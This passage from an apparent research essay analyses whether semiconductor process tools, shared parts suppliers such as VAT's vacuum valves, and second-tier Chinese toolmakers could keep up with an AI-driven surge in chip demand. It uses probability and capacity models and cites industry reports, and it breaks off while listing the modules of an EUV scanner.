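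A sole supplier can still grow quickly, though. Tokyo Electron has almost no competition in tracks but faces two large rivals in etchers. It expected its track revenue to grow by more than 50% in the year to March 2027, against more than 25% for its etchers, according to Envalith. Some of that growth will come from higher prices, but the company had also cut its product lead times from 4–5 months to 3–4.

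### The weak-link argument

If many steps depend on one or two vendors, process tools might be the more fragile side of the factory. Suppose there are 15 classes of process tool and each has a 95% chance of keeping up with a surge. If the chances are independent, all 15 keep up with probability

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

The chance that at least one class of process tool ran short would be slightly above 50%. For a 90% chance that every class kept up with demand, each would need a 99.3% chance of doing so. If ASML had a 60% chance of keeping up, it would be more likely to keep up than all the process tool classes together.

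Having several vendors doesn't always make supply more reliable. Suppose a class of tools has two vendors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting its orders. If either could supply the whole class, the chance of a shortage would be only 4%. If each made the tool of record for a different step, the factory would need both, and the chance of a shortage would be 36%, compared with 20% if one such vendor supplied both steps.

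The 0.46 depends heavily on the assumptions, including the number of classes. According to a passage quoted on SemiWiki, most tools other than lithography serve only a few steps, so one could easily count more than 15 classes. Using the 22 segments in SEMI's statistics gives 0.32. But dividing the same machines into finer categories doesn't make the factory riskier. The probability falls because the calculation treats two kinds of etcher from the same Lam plant as independent risks.

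In reality, the chances are correlated, because toolmakers share some parts suppliers and sell to the same few chipmakers. Suppose half of each class's 5% risk comes from a shock that hits every class at once and the other half from problems specific to that class. The probability that all 15 classes keep up is then about 0.66. If the whole risk were shared, it would be 0.95.

Some evidence suggests that vendors share limits. Early in 2026, Lam told investors that a shortage of cleanroom space was holding back equipment spending, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Lam Research Corp Earnings Call*. Such a shortage delays every class of equipment at once, including scanners. But Cao and Johnson (2026), in *Peer-Indexed Performance*, found that growth among the ten largest equipment vendors ranged from −7.5% to 28.4% in 2025, in a market that grew by 11.3%. Those differences reflect demand as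 well as supply, but they are too wide for the companies to be moving in step. The joint probability for 15 classes at 95% each is probably between 0.46 and 0.95, a range too wide to settle much.

### Spare capacity in process tools

Chipmakers also don't run every class of machine at its limit, because the queue of waiting wafers lengthens sharply as a class nears full use. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait at 95% utilisation is more than three times the wait at 85%. Small groups of machines are especially vulnerable because they have little backup. INFICON's *Managing One-of-a-Kind Tools* (2024) advises factories to increase the standby time on such tools.

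The cheapest way to shorten the queues is to buy extra machines where they cost least. *A Tool Portfolio Planning Methodology for Semiconductor Wafer Fabs* (Kao and Chou, 2000) gives a method for choosing them. For each group of machines, the planner calculates how much time one more machine would save per dollar, buys the machine with the best ratio, and repeats. In the paper's example, spending 4% more on critical groups cut the time wafers took to get through the factory by 27%. The paper also let one group take over work from another where the process allowed it, which reduces the number of weak links at some loss of efficiency.

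Kao and Chou identify the groups only by number, so their result doesn't show that scanners were the constraint in that factory. But the logic of the method suggests that they should be. Semiconductor Digest describes lithography systems as the most expensive in the factory, and if one class of tool has to run at its limit, a planner would want it to be the one whose idle hours cost the most. The other tools then need enough spare capacity to keep the scanners busy.

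In a well-planned factory, scanners would be the bottleneck in normal times because the planners wanted it that way. Reports that lithography is the bottleneck therefore don't mean that scanners would be the hardest machines to get more of in a surge.

Slack in process tools would also only delay a shortage of them. Suppose, as a guess, that process tools have 15% to spare when the scanners are full. If scanner capacity then grows by 20% a year and process-tool capacity by 10%, the slack runs out in about 19 months. Wafers would take longer to get through the factory well before then.

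Chipmakers could deliberately buy spare machines, at least in the cheaper classes. Metrology and inspection (which the industry calls process control) took 7.4% of equipment spending in fiscal 2025, according to the Henry Fund. Buying 20% more of those machines than a factory needs would add about 1.5% to its equipment bill, a small price for keeping the other machines from sitting idle. Doing the same for every class except lithography would add about 16%, using SemiAnalysis' estimate that lithography makes up 22% of sales. Overbuying therefore makes sense when chipmakers know which one or two classes are likely to run short, but it is expensive when any of 15 might.

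Meeting a surge in orders also requires vendors with spare capacity, and they have reason to hesitate before adding it. TrendForce cites a warning from the Korean outlet Bloter that companies spending heavily in a boom could suffer if demand weakens. Makers of expensive tools can keep spare capacity too. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid boom. The company then prepared extra manufacturing capacity to use when needed, and was using it by April 2026.

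## Parts that the toolmakers all depend on

A toolmaker can use extra manufacturing capacity only if it gets enough parts. The third premise was that competing vendors can expand without needing the same parts from the same suppliers. An etch or deposition tool contains from several thousand to more than ten thousand parts, according to 俊熹, and one missing part can stop the toolmaker from shipping it.

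### What goes into the machines

A wafer enters an etch chamber through a vacuum valve, which then seals behind it. Dry pumps, which use no oil that could contaminate the wafer, draw out the air. Gas-flow controllers let in a measured amount of each gas, and a second valve in front of the pump keeps the pressure steady. A radio-frequency power supply turns the gas into plasma. The wafer sits on an electrostatic chuck, which grips it with electric charge and controls its temperature. Ceramic parts protect the chamber's metal from erosion by the plasma. Deposition chambers use most of the same parts, though some rely on heat instead of plasma.

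Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron can therefore compete for the same order and then wait for the same valve. 俊熹 names the makers in the first four rows of this table:

| Part | Main makers | Reported concentration |
|---|---|---|
| High-end vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland) | VAT above 90% |
| Gas-flow controllers | Horiba (Japan), MKS (US) | five largest about 85% |
| Dry pumps | Ebara (Japan), Edwards (UK), Pfeiffer (Germany) | no figure |
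| Precision ceramics | Kyocera, Sumitomo (Japan) | no figure |
| Radio-frequency power supplies | Advanced Energy, MKS (US) | no figure |
| Electrostatic chucks | Shinko Electric, NGK, TOTO (Japan) | no figure |

Other firms combine parts into larger units before the toolmaker receives them. *Why Semiconductor Equipment Suppliers Are Crushing Their Customers in 2026* (Castellano, 2026) describes suppliers of fluid-delivery systems and robotics, and discusses two American subsystem makers, Ichor and Ultra Clean.

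An optical inspection tool needs a different set of parts: a lamp or laser, lenses, a stage that moves the wafer, image sensors, and electronics that compare the images fast enough to keep up with the stage. The electronics often include ordinary processors and FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Most optical tools work in air, so a shortage of vacuum valves would affect them much less than etchers.

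### Checking the market shares

The 90% figure for VAT is too high for the market as a whole. VAT Group's *Group results* for 2025 puts the company's share of semiconductor and related vacuum valves at around 70%, and the chairman's letter in its *Summary Report 2025* claims over 70% of vacuum valves. Komachine's *VAT Group* gives 70% to 75% across all segments and over 90% in leading-edge chipmaking, which is the more relevant share for AI chips. Komachine is a company directory, so it is weak support for the higher figure, but a 90% share at the leading edge is compatible with about 70% overall.

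俊熹 gives no source for the claim that five firms hold 85% of the flow controller market. Even if it's right, they hold an average of 17% each, so if one failed to expand, it would matter much less than if VAT did. A toolmaker would still have to test another firm's controller before using it, since a small error in gas flow can change the etch.

### How long toolmakers waited in 2026

The most specific reports of long waits come from ETNews, a Korean trade newspaper. *반도체 장비 부품 납기 2배로…최대 40개월도 걸려* (권, September 2026) quotes a senior manager at a Korean maker of deposition tools, whose wait for parts had grown from 4 months to 10. A maker of laser tools faced a wait of up to 40 months for a key part from Japan. It had offered to pay extra for faster delivery, but the supplier said it didn't have the capacity. A third firm, which makes packaging tools and buys its parts within Korea, was waiting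 more than 6 months instead of 4.

That evidence comes from only three unnamed Korean toolmakers and an unnamed industry source. None of the five largest toolmakers is Korean, and a parts maker with too many orders has good reason to serve its largest customers first, so smaller firms may wait much longer than Lam or Applied Materials. The 40-month wait applies to one unnamed part for one kind of tool. But waits for complete machines had also more than doubled, according to *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다* (권, 2026), so larger vendors were probably short of something too.

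For inspection tools, 俊熹 cites Korean press reports that the wait for FPGAs had risen from 8–10 weeks to as many as 52, and that the price of some processors had risen from 1 million won to 3 million. One Korean inspection-tool maker had to postpone delivery to Samsung by three months, on an order worth more than 10 billion won, because parts were late. The three-month delay suggests that this firm didn't face the full 52-week wait or had some parts in stock.

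Toolmakers are therefore waiting for chips they need to build chipmaking equipment. This shortage should be one of the easier ones to fix, because toolmakers need very few chips compared with data centres and chipmakers have an obvious interest in supplying them first.

VAT's accounts provide a broader measure than interviews. Dividing its order backlog by its current sales shows how long the backlog would take to clear. The figures come from Quartr's *VAT Group (VACN) Q3 2025 TU earnings summary* (2025), VAT Group's *Record Q2 order intake of CHF 500 million* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, a company release on Börse Online.

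| Millions of Swiss francs | New orders | Sales | Unfilled orders at end of quarter | Months of sales in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 238 | 258 | 259 | 3.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 356 | 221 | 431 | 5.9 |
| April–June 2026 | 500 | 291 | 648 | 6.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 697 | 376 | 980 | 7.8 |

The queue grew to 2.6 times its earlier length in a year, about the same proportion as the increase from 4 to 10 months at the Korean deposition-tool maker. But some customers may have ordered for delivery well into 2027, so not everyone is necessarily waiting eight months.

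Toolmakers are also ordering more valves than they need right away. VAT's third-quarter orders were 193% higher than a year earlier, while VAT expected equipment spending to grow by only about 23% in 2026. Part of the gap is due to weak orders in 2025. According to 俊熹, toolmakers were also refilling stocks of parts that they had run down during the last downturn, and adding some extra for safety. Restocking makes demand for parts grow faster than demand for machines.

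### Five toolmakers and one valve supplier

Suppose five toolmakers each built 100 machines last year and each plan to build 150 this year. Every machine needs one set of valves. All the valves come from one supplier, which made 500 sets last year and can make 20% more this year.

machines built = smaller of (assembly capacity, valve sets available) = smaller of (750, 600) = 600

The five toolmakers together grow by 20% and have enough idle capacity to assemble another 150 machines. The number of toolmakers does not change the answer.

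If the toolmakers had 75 sets of valves in stock, they could build 675 machines, an increase of 35%. That would use up the stock, so if the supplier grew by another 20% the next year, to 720 sets, the toolmakers could build only 7% more machines than the year before. Stocks therefore bring growth forward without adding to it. Building up stocks during a shortage makes it worse. If the toolmakers put 75 of this year's 600 sets into storage, they could build only 525 machines.

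A second supplier helps in proportion to its size. Suppose the main supplier starts with 70% of the market, close to VAT's estimate of its own share, and grows by 20%, from 350 sets to 420. Its competitors would have to grow from 150 sets to 330 for the toolmakers to get the 750 sets their full plan requires. If the competitors grew by 50%, the total would be 645. If the main supplier started with 90%, the competitors would have to more than quadruple their output to reach 750.

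| Case | Machines built | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no stocks | 600 | 20% |
| One supplier, toolmakers use 75 sets from stock | 675 | 35% |
| One supplier, toolmakers add 75 sets to stock | 525 | 5% |
| Main supplier has 70%, competitors grow by 50% | 645 | 29% |
| Main supplier has 90%, competitors grow by 50% | 615 | 23% |

How the supplier divides the valves also matters. If it gives its favourite customer all 150 sets, the other four share 450 and grow by 12.5% each. This doesn't change the total number of machines built if all five make the same kind. But if each makes a different class of machine and a factory needs all five classes, factories can expand by only 12.5%, which is less than if the supplier had divided the valves evenly.

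### How fast VAT has grown

When demand surged in the first half of 2026, VAT's orders rose 75% but its sales fell 8%, according to VAT Group's *Half-Year Report 2026* (2026). Without currency changes, sales would have been flat. The company wrote that "the entire supply chain is now playing catch-up". In the third quarter, sales were 46% higher than a year earlier, but over the first nine months they were only about 9% higher. The 20% in the example is above the growth rate for the year so far but below the recent pace.

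Before the surge, VAT said in its 2025 report that it could raise output by 30% or more from one quarter to the next. Its sales then rose by 32% in the second quarter and 29% in the third, which fits that claim. VAT expects its factories to produce more than 450 million francs' worth a quarter by the end of 2026, about 75% more than its sales in the last quarter of 2025.

VAT achieved this mostly by hiring. It added more than 700 employees in six months, nearly 90% of them temporary and more than half in Malaysia, where it already had an empty building. Its capital spending was only 4% of sales. So 俊熹's estimate that parts makers need two to three years to expand doesn't apply to a firm with spare floor space.

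A longer surge would be harder to meet. VAT's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were only about 31% above the quarterly average of 286 million francs in 2022, its previous peak year, so much of the rebound since 2025 may have used capacity that VAT already had. If demand doubled again in 2027, VAT would need to produce 900 million francs' worth a quarter, or 3.6 billion a year. Its target for the Malaysian site is about 1.2 billion a year. VAT would have to put up new buildings, and the longer estimate would then apply.

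VAT also depends on its own suppliers. Its sales fell by about 37 million francs between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. Supply disruptions linked to the conflict in the Middle East delayed 20 to 25 million francs of revenue, according to Quartr's *VAT Group (VACN) Q1 2026 TU earnings summary* (2026). That delay would explain more than half of the fall. VAT has since added suppliers and stocked more key components. Its inventories rose 44% in the first half of the year, which helps VAT but puts more pressure on its suppliers.

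Production of other parts may be harder to expand than production of valves. VAT's new workers mostly went into machining, assembly and making rubber seals, jobs that a company can teach fairly quickly. High-end ceramics need special aluminium nitride powder, heat treatment and extremely precise machining, and 俊熹 says that the share of usable parts from a new plant rises slowly. Output figures for the ceramics makers would be a better test than VAT's of whether parts supply could keep up with a surge in demand.

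The third premise is therefore wrong about suppliers, because the toolmakers do share some of them. These shared suppliers would limit the toolmakers only if they couldn't grow quickly enough. VAT, one of these suppliers, grew fast enough in the third quarter to support growth of more than 40% in the machines that use its valves.

Shared suppliers are another reason to think the chance that all 15 classes of process tool keep up with a surge is toward the higher end of the earlier range of 46% to 95%. But a single slow parts maker could also lower the chance for most classes below the 95% assumed for each.

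### Why parts makers hesitate

A parts maker that decides at the end of 2026 to build a plant would start producing between late 2028 and late 2029. One industry source, quoted in JRJ's *韩国半导体零部件供应严重短缺、交货周期拉长 有设备商或要等40个月* (2026), said it was already too late to expand to meet current demand, and that suppliers were holding back from expanding because nobody knew when the AI boom would end.

Parts suppliers have recently seen how suddenly a boom can end. VAT's valve orders fell 43%, from 971 million francs in 2022 to 554 million in 2023, and its total sales fell 23%. According to 俊熹, many parts makers outside China were cutting capacity around that time. As recently as the autumn of 2025, VAT's orders were falling, and it withdrew its forecast that they would rise that year. A supplier that planned its factories around that quarter would have badly underestimated demand by the spring.

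Castellano notes that the suppliers Ichor and Ultra Clean get most of their revenue from one or two customers, so their earnings swing more in a downturn than the toolmakers' do.

A simple calculation shows why a supplier might reasonably wait. Suppose that a new plant would earn 50 million francs more than it costs if the boom lasts, and lose 60 million if the boom ends before it opens. With p as the chance that the boom lasts, building pays on average if:

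p × 50 > (1 − p) × 60

The supplier should build only if it thinks the chance is above about 55%. Even if a toolmaker put the chance at 50% and badly wanted the extra parts, the supplier would still be right not to build.

### What toolmakers can do about it

Toolmakers could reduce the supplier's risk by paying in advance. Suppose they pay 40 million francs up front. If the boom lasts, the money counts towards later deliveries. If the boom ends, the supplier keeps the money, and its loss shrinks from 60 million to 20 million francs. By the same calculation, the supplier should now build if it thinks the boom has more than a 29% chance of lasting.

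Toolmakers can afford to do this. VAT's total sales in 2025 were only about 1% of that year's spending on wafer fab equipment, and a missing valve can delay the sale of a machine worth millions. 俊熹 reports that chipmakers are already paying ASML in advance for machines due in two years, in effect financing its expansion. Toolmakers could pay their own suppliers in advance too. That would get a plant started sooner but wouldn't make it much faster to build, and the Korean laser-tool maker found that money couldn't shorten its wait at all.

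Qualifying a second supplier is also slow. A new valve that sheds a few particles can ruin wafers, so toolmakers and chipmakers both want to test it thoroughly. VAT says its products usually start bringing in revenue two to five years after a customer chooses them for a new design. A competitor would probably need about as long, though perhaps less for a close copy of an existing part. Toolmakers have been moving towards a single supplier, with VAT's share rising from around 50% in 2016 to around 70% in 2025, according to VAT Group's *Our milestones*. That probably made sense when valves were plentiful, because VAT's were good and testing alternatives cost money.

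A toolmaker can also make its own parts. Lam owns Silfex, an American company that makes silicon parts for etch chambers, which gives Lam control over their supply. But a toolmaker starting from nothing would need the same skilled workers, machining equipment and testing as an outside supplier. Making parts in-house makes most sense for those that wear out and need regular replacement, since they sell even when chipmakers stop buying new machines.

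In the first year of a surge, toolmakers would depend mostly on stocks, extra shifts and their suppliers' empty floor space. New plants and second suppliers would begin to help around the third year, and only if someone had paid for them near the start of the surge. This delay is a serious problem if chipmakers want to double capacity every year, but much less of one if equipment spending grows by 20% to 30% a year.

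### Which parts scanners need too

A shortage of shared parts would affect ASML as well. VAT says it already sells products for lithography as well as for deposition and etch. EUV scanners need valves and pumps to maintain their vacuum, flow controllers for the hydrogen that helps keep their mirrors clean, and electrostatic chucks because suction can't hold a wafer in a vacuum. Immersion DUV scanners expose wafers outside a vacuum, so a valve shortage would hardly affect them. Both kinds of scanner need precision ceramics. Both also contain large amounts of control electronics, so a chip shortage like the one in inspection tools could delay either.

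A valve shortage would probably hurt ASML less than it would hurt the makers of process tools. ASML builds far fewer machines, so it needs fewer valves, and VAT describes deposition and etch as its core markets. ASML also has more reason to pay whatever a valve costs, because a missing one would hold up a much more expensive machine.

In the valve example, suppose scanners used 10 of last year's 500 sets and process tools used the other 490. If ASML wants 50% more and outbids everyone else, it takes 15 of this year's 600 sets. The process-tool makers get the other 585, 19% more than last year. Process tools could therefore run short before scanners in a shortage of shared parts, even though ASML uses the same supplier.

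ASML would keep its advantage only as long as it could get the parts that nobody else buys. All of Zeiss's EUV mirrors and all EUV light sources already go into ASML's scanners, so it can't get more of them by outbidding a competitor.

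## What a less productive tool is worth

When the usual toolmakers can't deliver enough process tools, a chipmaker can try a second-tier vendor, one that leading chipmakers don't usually choose. The fourth premise was that such a vendor's machines can fill the gaps. If that's right, chipmakers can ease a shortage of process tools in a way they can't ease a shortage of EUV scanners, because nobody sells a second-tier EUV scanner.

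How much a weaker machine helps depends on what is wrong with it. A slow etcher means the factory needs more etchers, while one that damages wafers also wastes the time of every machine that has already worked on them, including the scanners.

### Slower machines

Leaving damaged wafers aside for now, a machine's effective capacity (the good passes it completes in a year) depends on its speed and running time. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading vendor's etch chamber handles 15 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, while a second-tier chamber handles 12 wafers an hour, 80% as many, and runs 85% of the time. The first completes about 118,000 passes a year and the second about 89,000, or 76% as many. A factory would need about 132 second-tier chambers to match the capacity of 100 of the leader's.

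A chipmaker pays the same per pass if the second-tier chamber costs 24% less than a first-tier one, but its etch bill rises by 32% if the two chambers are priced equally. Etchers make up about 22% of spending on wafer fab equipment, according to Gartner figures in 中微公司's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the annual report of the Chinese etch specialist AMEC. At equal prices, the total equipment bill would therefore rise by about 7%, which a chipmaker in a boom could easily afford.

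The extra chambers also take up more floor space, and they need 32% more valves and power supplies for the same work. If toolmakers are already short of those parts, slower machines make the shortage worse.

Slowness does no harm beyond the class, though. Slow etchers don't give the scanners any extra work.

### Machines that ruin wafers

Now suppose that second-tier machines do 20 of the steps and that each step ruins an extra 0.5% of wafers. These numbers are illustrative too. The share of wafers that survives all 20 steps is:

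0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

The factory loses about 9.5% of its wafers and has to start 10.5% more to finish the same number.

The extra scanner work depends on when the factory notices the damage. If it finds the damage only when testing the finished chips, every ruined wafer has already had all its exposures, and scanner passes rise by 10.5%. If it scraps each wafer right after the bad step, and both bad steps and exposures are spread evenly through the process, the rise is about 5%. The true figure is probably closer to 10.5%, since many defects ruin a few chips on a wafer and show up only in testing.

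By Patel's figures, the 3 nm wafers for a one-gigawatt data centre need 1.1 million EUV passes. Making up for lost yield with 10.5% more passes would take about a fifth of one scanner's annual capacity. If ASML could expand the stock of scanners by 15% in a year, the same yield loss across the industry would use up about 70% of that increase.

Poor etchers can therefore worsen a scanner shortage. If etchers are what the factory lacks, however, its scanners have idle hours, and exposing a few wafers in vain costs much less. Take a factory with enough scanners for 100 wafers a day but enough good etchers for only 80:

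| Etchers in use | Wafers started | Good wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading vendor's only | 80 | 80 |
| Second-tier etchers added, handling only the other 20 wafers | 100 | 98 |
| Second-tier etchers added, with every wafer passing through some of them | 100 | 90 |

Even in the last case, the factory gains 10 wafers a day. A weak machine is worth installing as long as the gap it fills is bigger than the yield loss it causes. This supports the fourth premise, because chipmakers would turn to second-tier process tools mainly when process tools were scarce, which is when ruined wafers waste the least scanner time.

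### How much Chinese factories buy at home

China is the main source of evidence because its chipmakers buy second-tier tools on a large scale. In the most widely quoted figures, domestic machines made up 35% of the total in 2025, up from 25% in 2024. The share was above 40% in etch and deposition, 25% in metrology and 18% in lithography.

TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) attributes these figures to the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as reported by three Chinese-language news outlets. Van Gerven's *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026) takes the same numbers from the association, so the many articles that repeat them are not independent evidence for them.

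The articles also differ on what the 35% measures. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) describes it as a share of purchases, while its *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* describes it as a share of equipment in use. Only a share of purchases makes sense. If Chinese factories started the year with 100 machines, 25 of them domestic, and bought 15 more, all 15 would have had to be Chinese to bring the domestic share of machines in use to about 35% (40 of 115).

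Two independent estimates are much lower. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts the domestic share at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein put it at 21%, up from 16% in 2024.

| Class | Industry association | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| All equipment | 35% | 21% |
| Etch | above 40% | 31% (dry etch) |
| Deposition | above 40% | 27% |
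| Metrology and inspection | 25% | 10% |
| Lithography | 18% | little progress |

The association may count machines while the others count spending, which would raise its figure for the Chinese share if Chinese machines are cheaper. It also had a government target of 30% to beat. A figure in the low twenties is probably the better estimate of the share of spending, but the classes rank in the same order in both columns.

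Most of the 18% in lithography is machines for older chips and packaging, according to Tom's Hardware. A state-owned firm planned to make about five immersion DUV scanners in 2026, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. The state-owned firm has published no throughput figures.

### Why the Chinese share grew

These shares aren't good evidence for the quality of Chinese tools, because chipmakers mostly didn't choose them freely. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC used to prefer American machines and hardly gave domestic firms a chance. That changed when the United States tightened its export restrictions in 2023 (Daily Sabah, *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025).

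The same article describes an unpublished rule. Three people told Reuters that in recent months officials had required chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. The rule leads chipmakers to buy Chinese machines even where foreign ones are still on sale.

By the association's figures, the domestic share rose from about 10% in 2022 to 25% in 2024, more than doubling before the rule that Reuters described in late 2025. Export controls, subsidies and better machines must account for most of that earlier growth. The rule may explain part of the later jump to 35%.

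Officials relax the rule for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools aren't yet fully available, which suggests that Chinese tools still lag at the leading edge. One source said officials eventually want factories to use only domestic equipment. If the 50% applies to a factory's equipment as a whole, as Reuters describes it, the chipmaker can choose which classes to buy at home, and it would presumably start with those that harm its output least. The high shares in etch and deposition are therefore some evidence that Chinese tools of those kinds work reasonably well, at least compared with Chinese metrology tools.

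Sales outside China would be a better test. AMEC's 5 nm etcher had entered validation at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, according to the January article from TrendForce. AMEC also claims in its annual report to have made batch sales of dielectric etchers to 3 nm lines outside China, though it names no customers. Neither Chinese purchasing rules nor American export controls would have forced those buyers to choose AMEC. But a foreign chipmaker might use AMEC's etchers for only a few easy steps, so even confirmed sales wouldn't show that they could replace Lam's at every step.

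### What is known about performance

There appear to be no public, independent measurements of wafers per hour, uptime or yield for machines from Naura, AMEC or Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition tools. The 76% and the 0.5% in the examples above could therefore understate or overstate how well these machines perform.

The vendors offer mostly general claims. Piotech (拓荆科技) says in its annual report summary, *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), that its machines match advanced foreign ones in performance and throughput, but it gives no numbers. According to research written for investors, its tools have average uptime above 90%, which would be level with foreign machines. AMEC says that one of its etchers can control the difference in etch rate between its two wafer positions to 0.02 nanometres a minute, which is impressive uniformity but doesn't show how often the machine breaks down.

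TrendForce reports utilisation above 90% for ACM Research's cleaning tools at the chipmaker Hua Hong. The tools must be very reliable if that is a share of all hours, but they could still break down often if it is a share of only the hours when they were available.

AMEC's report also concedes that Chinese equipment trails foreign equipment in range, performance and suitability for mass production. In March 2026, the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC joined a co-founder of SMIC in calling the Chinese tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware. They had a reason to be harsh because they were arguing for consolidation, but toolmakers rarely criticize their own products.

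According to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026), the main obstacle to qualifying Chinese tools for advanced chips is the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and factories. A toolmaker needs production data to find out why its machine ruins wafers, and it gets that data only once a factory installs the machine. Forced purchases may have helped toolmakers get this data. One of Reuters' sources said the 50% rule was making Naura's etchers improve faster. Chipmakers elsewhere, under no such pressure, may not install a second-tier vendor's machines until a shortage has begun.

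### Which steps tolerate a weaker tool

A small error matters less in a coarser pattern. An error of one nanometre is a tenth of the width of a 10-nanometre line but a thousandth of that of a one-micrometre wire. An advanced chip contains both, because its upper wiring layers are far coarser than its lowest ones. A chipmaker could therefore use less precise machines for some steps even on its most advanced wafers.

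Steps that treat the whole wafer surface the same way are also easier than steps that cut a precise shape. Stripping resist is one such step. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China had drawn level with Japan in the market for dry stripping tools by 2024. China's share also rose by eight percentage points in both dry etch and polishing between 2019 and 2024. Oxidation and diffusion furnaces also treat the whole wafer at once, and Naura supplies more than 60% of those on SMIC's 28 nm lines.

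Deposition leaves less room for error when the film stays in the chip. Piotech (拓荆科技, 2022) explained in its prospectus that customers check the film's thickness, evenness and stress, and later test the finished chips for reliability and lifetime. Qualifying a deposition tool can therefore take longer than qualifying other machines. Films that serve only as temporary masks shouldn't need as much of this testing.

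A weak inspection tool misses defects, so the factory keeps making the same mistake for longer, even though the tool itself doesn't damage wafers. This might be one reason Chinese chipmakers still buy most of their metrology and inspection tools abroad.

At least one second-tier vendor, the Chinese company AMEC, gets more than the easy steps. AMEC says customers began mass production in 2024 with its etcher for very deep, narrow holes in memory chips, and used it for similarly deep trenches in 2025. This looks like the kind of step for which Lam held the whole NAND market in 2023. If so, AMEC had a tool in production for it about two years before Tokyo Electron's new machine was due. But AMEC names no customers and gives no yield, and a memory maker cut off from Lam's best machines might accept a tool that Samsung would reject.

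A chipmaker could get most of the benefit of second-tier machines with little yield loss by using them only for the steps that tolerate a weaker machine. Suppose half of a wafer's 100 etch passes do. If second-tier etchers handled those 50, the leading vendors' new etchers would do only the other 50 and could support twice as many wafers. This would work only if the chipmaker had already qualified the second-tier machine for each of those steps.

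### Delivery times

In August 2026, Rißka compared in *Fabrikausrüstung* a nine-month delivery time for AMEC's machines with 18 to 24 months for front-end equipment in general (the machines that process wafers). The longer figure came from a post on the Chinese platform WeChat and covered everything from lithography onwards, so it isn't a fair comparison for an etcher.

TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) cites the Chinese outlet ijiwei as reporting that lead times for conventional etch and deposition tools had doubled to 12 months, compared with about 9 for AMEC and 10 for Piotech. AMEC's lead time was therefore about three months shorter than those of other etch vendors.

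Even three months can make up for slowness for a while. Take the second-tier chamber with 76% of the leader's effective capacity, and suppose that both machines start work as soon as they arrive. With t as the number of months since the order, the leader's machine catches up in total passes when:

0.76 × (t − 9) = t − 12

That happens after about 21 months. If the leader's machine took 24 months to arrive, the slower one would stay ahead for about six years.

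But machines don't start production as soon as they arrive. Piotech's prospectus says customers took 3 to 24 months to accept a machine after shipment, even when they had already qualified the model. Adding the current 10 months for delivery gives 13 to 34 months from order to acceptance. For a new customer or a new process, getting from first discussions to acceptance could take 6 to 24 months or more. The prospectus figures are from 2022, when Piotech was a much smaller company, and a factory may run some production wafers before it formally accepts a machine. Still, the wait for acceptance can easily cancel a three-month head start.

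The nine-month delivery time may not last either. According to ijiwei, waits for imported radio-frequency power supplies had grown to as much as 24 months. AMEC builds mostly to order and keeps only limited stocks of common components, so if it depends on imported power supplies, a large surge in orders would lengthen its delivery times.

### Could chipmakers outside China buy these machines?

Some already do, if AMEC's account is right. The company has sales and support offices in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United States. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports its chairman as saying that it had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines worldwide by June 2026. That total includes machines for making LEDs as well as chips.

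Politics will probably keep Chinese toolmakers' sales abroad small. TrendForce expects politics to limit their long-term growth, and a chipmaker with American customers or subsidies has good reason to avoid buying from them. Chinese toolmakers also have plenty of orders at home. The Chinese memory maker CXMT alone planned to add capacity in 2026 that would need 35 to 43 billion yuan of equipment, about three times the 2025 revenue of the toolmaker AMEC. Naura, another Chinese toolmaker, already had a full order book into early 2027.

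But Chinese tools can ease a shortage elsewhere without leaving China. When a Chinese factory buys an etcher from AMEC instead of Lam, Lam can sell that one to someone else. China bought 36.5% of the world's chip equipment in 2025. If that share also holds for etchers, Bernstein's 31% means Chinese vendors supplied about 11% of the world's etch tools by value. Their etch sales grew 37% that year, and another year at that rate would add about 4 percentage points to the growth of world supply. In deposition, where their sales grew 67%, it would add nearly 7 points.

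These are upper limits on the help to chipmakers elsewhere. Where export controls already stop Lam from selling to a Chinese factory, an AMEC sale there frees no Lam capacity for other customers. An etcher that Lam would have built for 28 nm chips in Shanghai may not suit a 2 nm line in Taiwan, although the parts and assembly workers might be usable for one that does. If half of the effect reached chipmakers outside China, they would get about 2 percentage points of extra growth in etchers and 3 in deposition tools. That would help when equipment spending is growing by 20% to 30% a year, but it would be far too little to close the gap if demand doubled and the leading vendors fell well behind.

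## What limits the supply of EUV exposures

Chipmakers can buy EUV scanners only from ASML, and the fifth premise was that ASML's supply chain can't grow as fast as the supply of process tools. Counting scanners isn't enough to test that premise, because chipmakers can get more exposures from faster models and from upgrades to the scanners they already own. They can also print some layers with fewer EUV exposures, though this means more work for other machines.

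### What goes into an EUV scanner

Patel divides an EUV scanner into four main modules. ASML needs a complete set for each scanner, so the module produced most slowly limits how many it can ship.

| Module | What it does | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Makes 13.5 nm light from droplets of tin | Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML owns |
| Optics | Carry the light to the mask and shrink its pattern onto the wafer | Zeiss, in Germany |
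| Reticle stage | Holds and moves the mask | ASML, in Wilton, Connecticut |
| Wafer stage | Holds and moves the wafer | ASML and its suppliers, in Europe |

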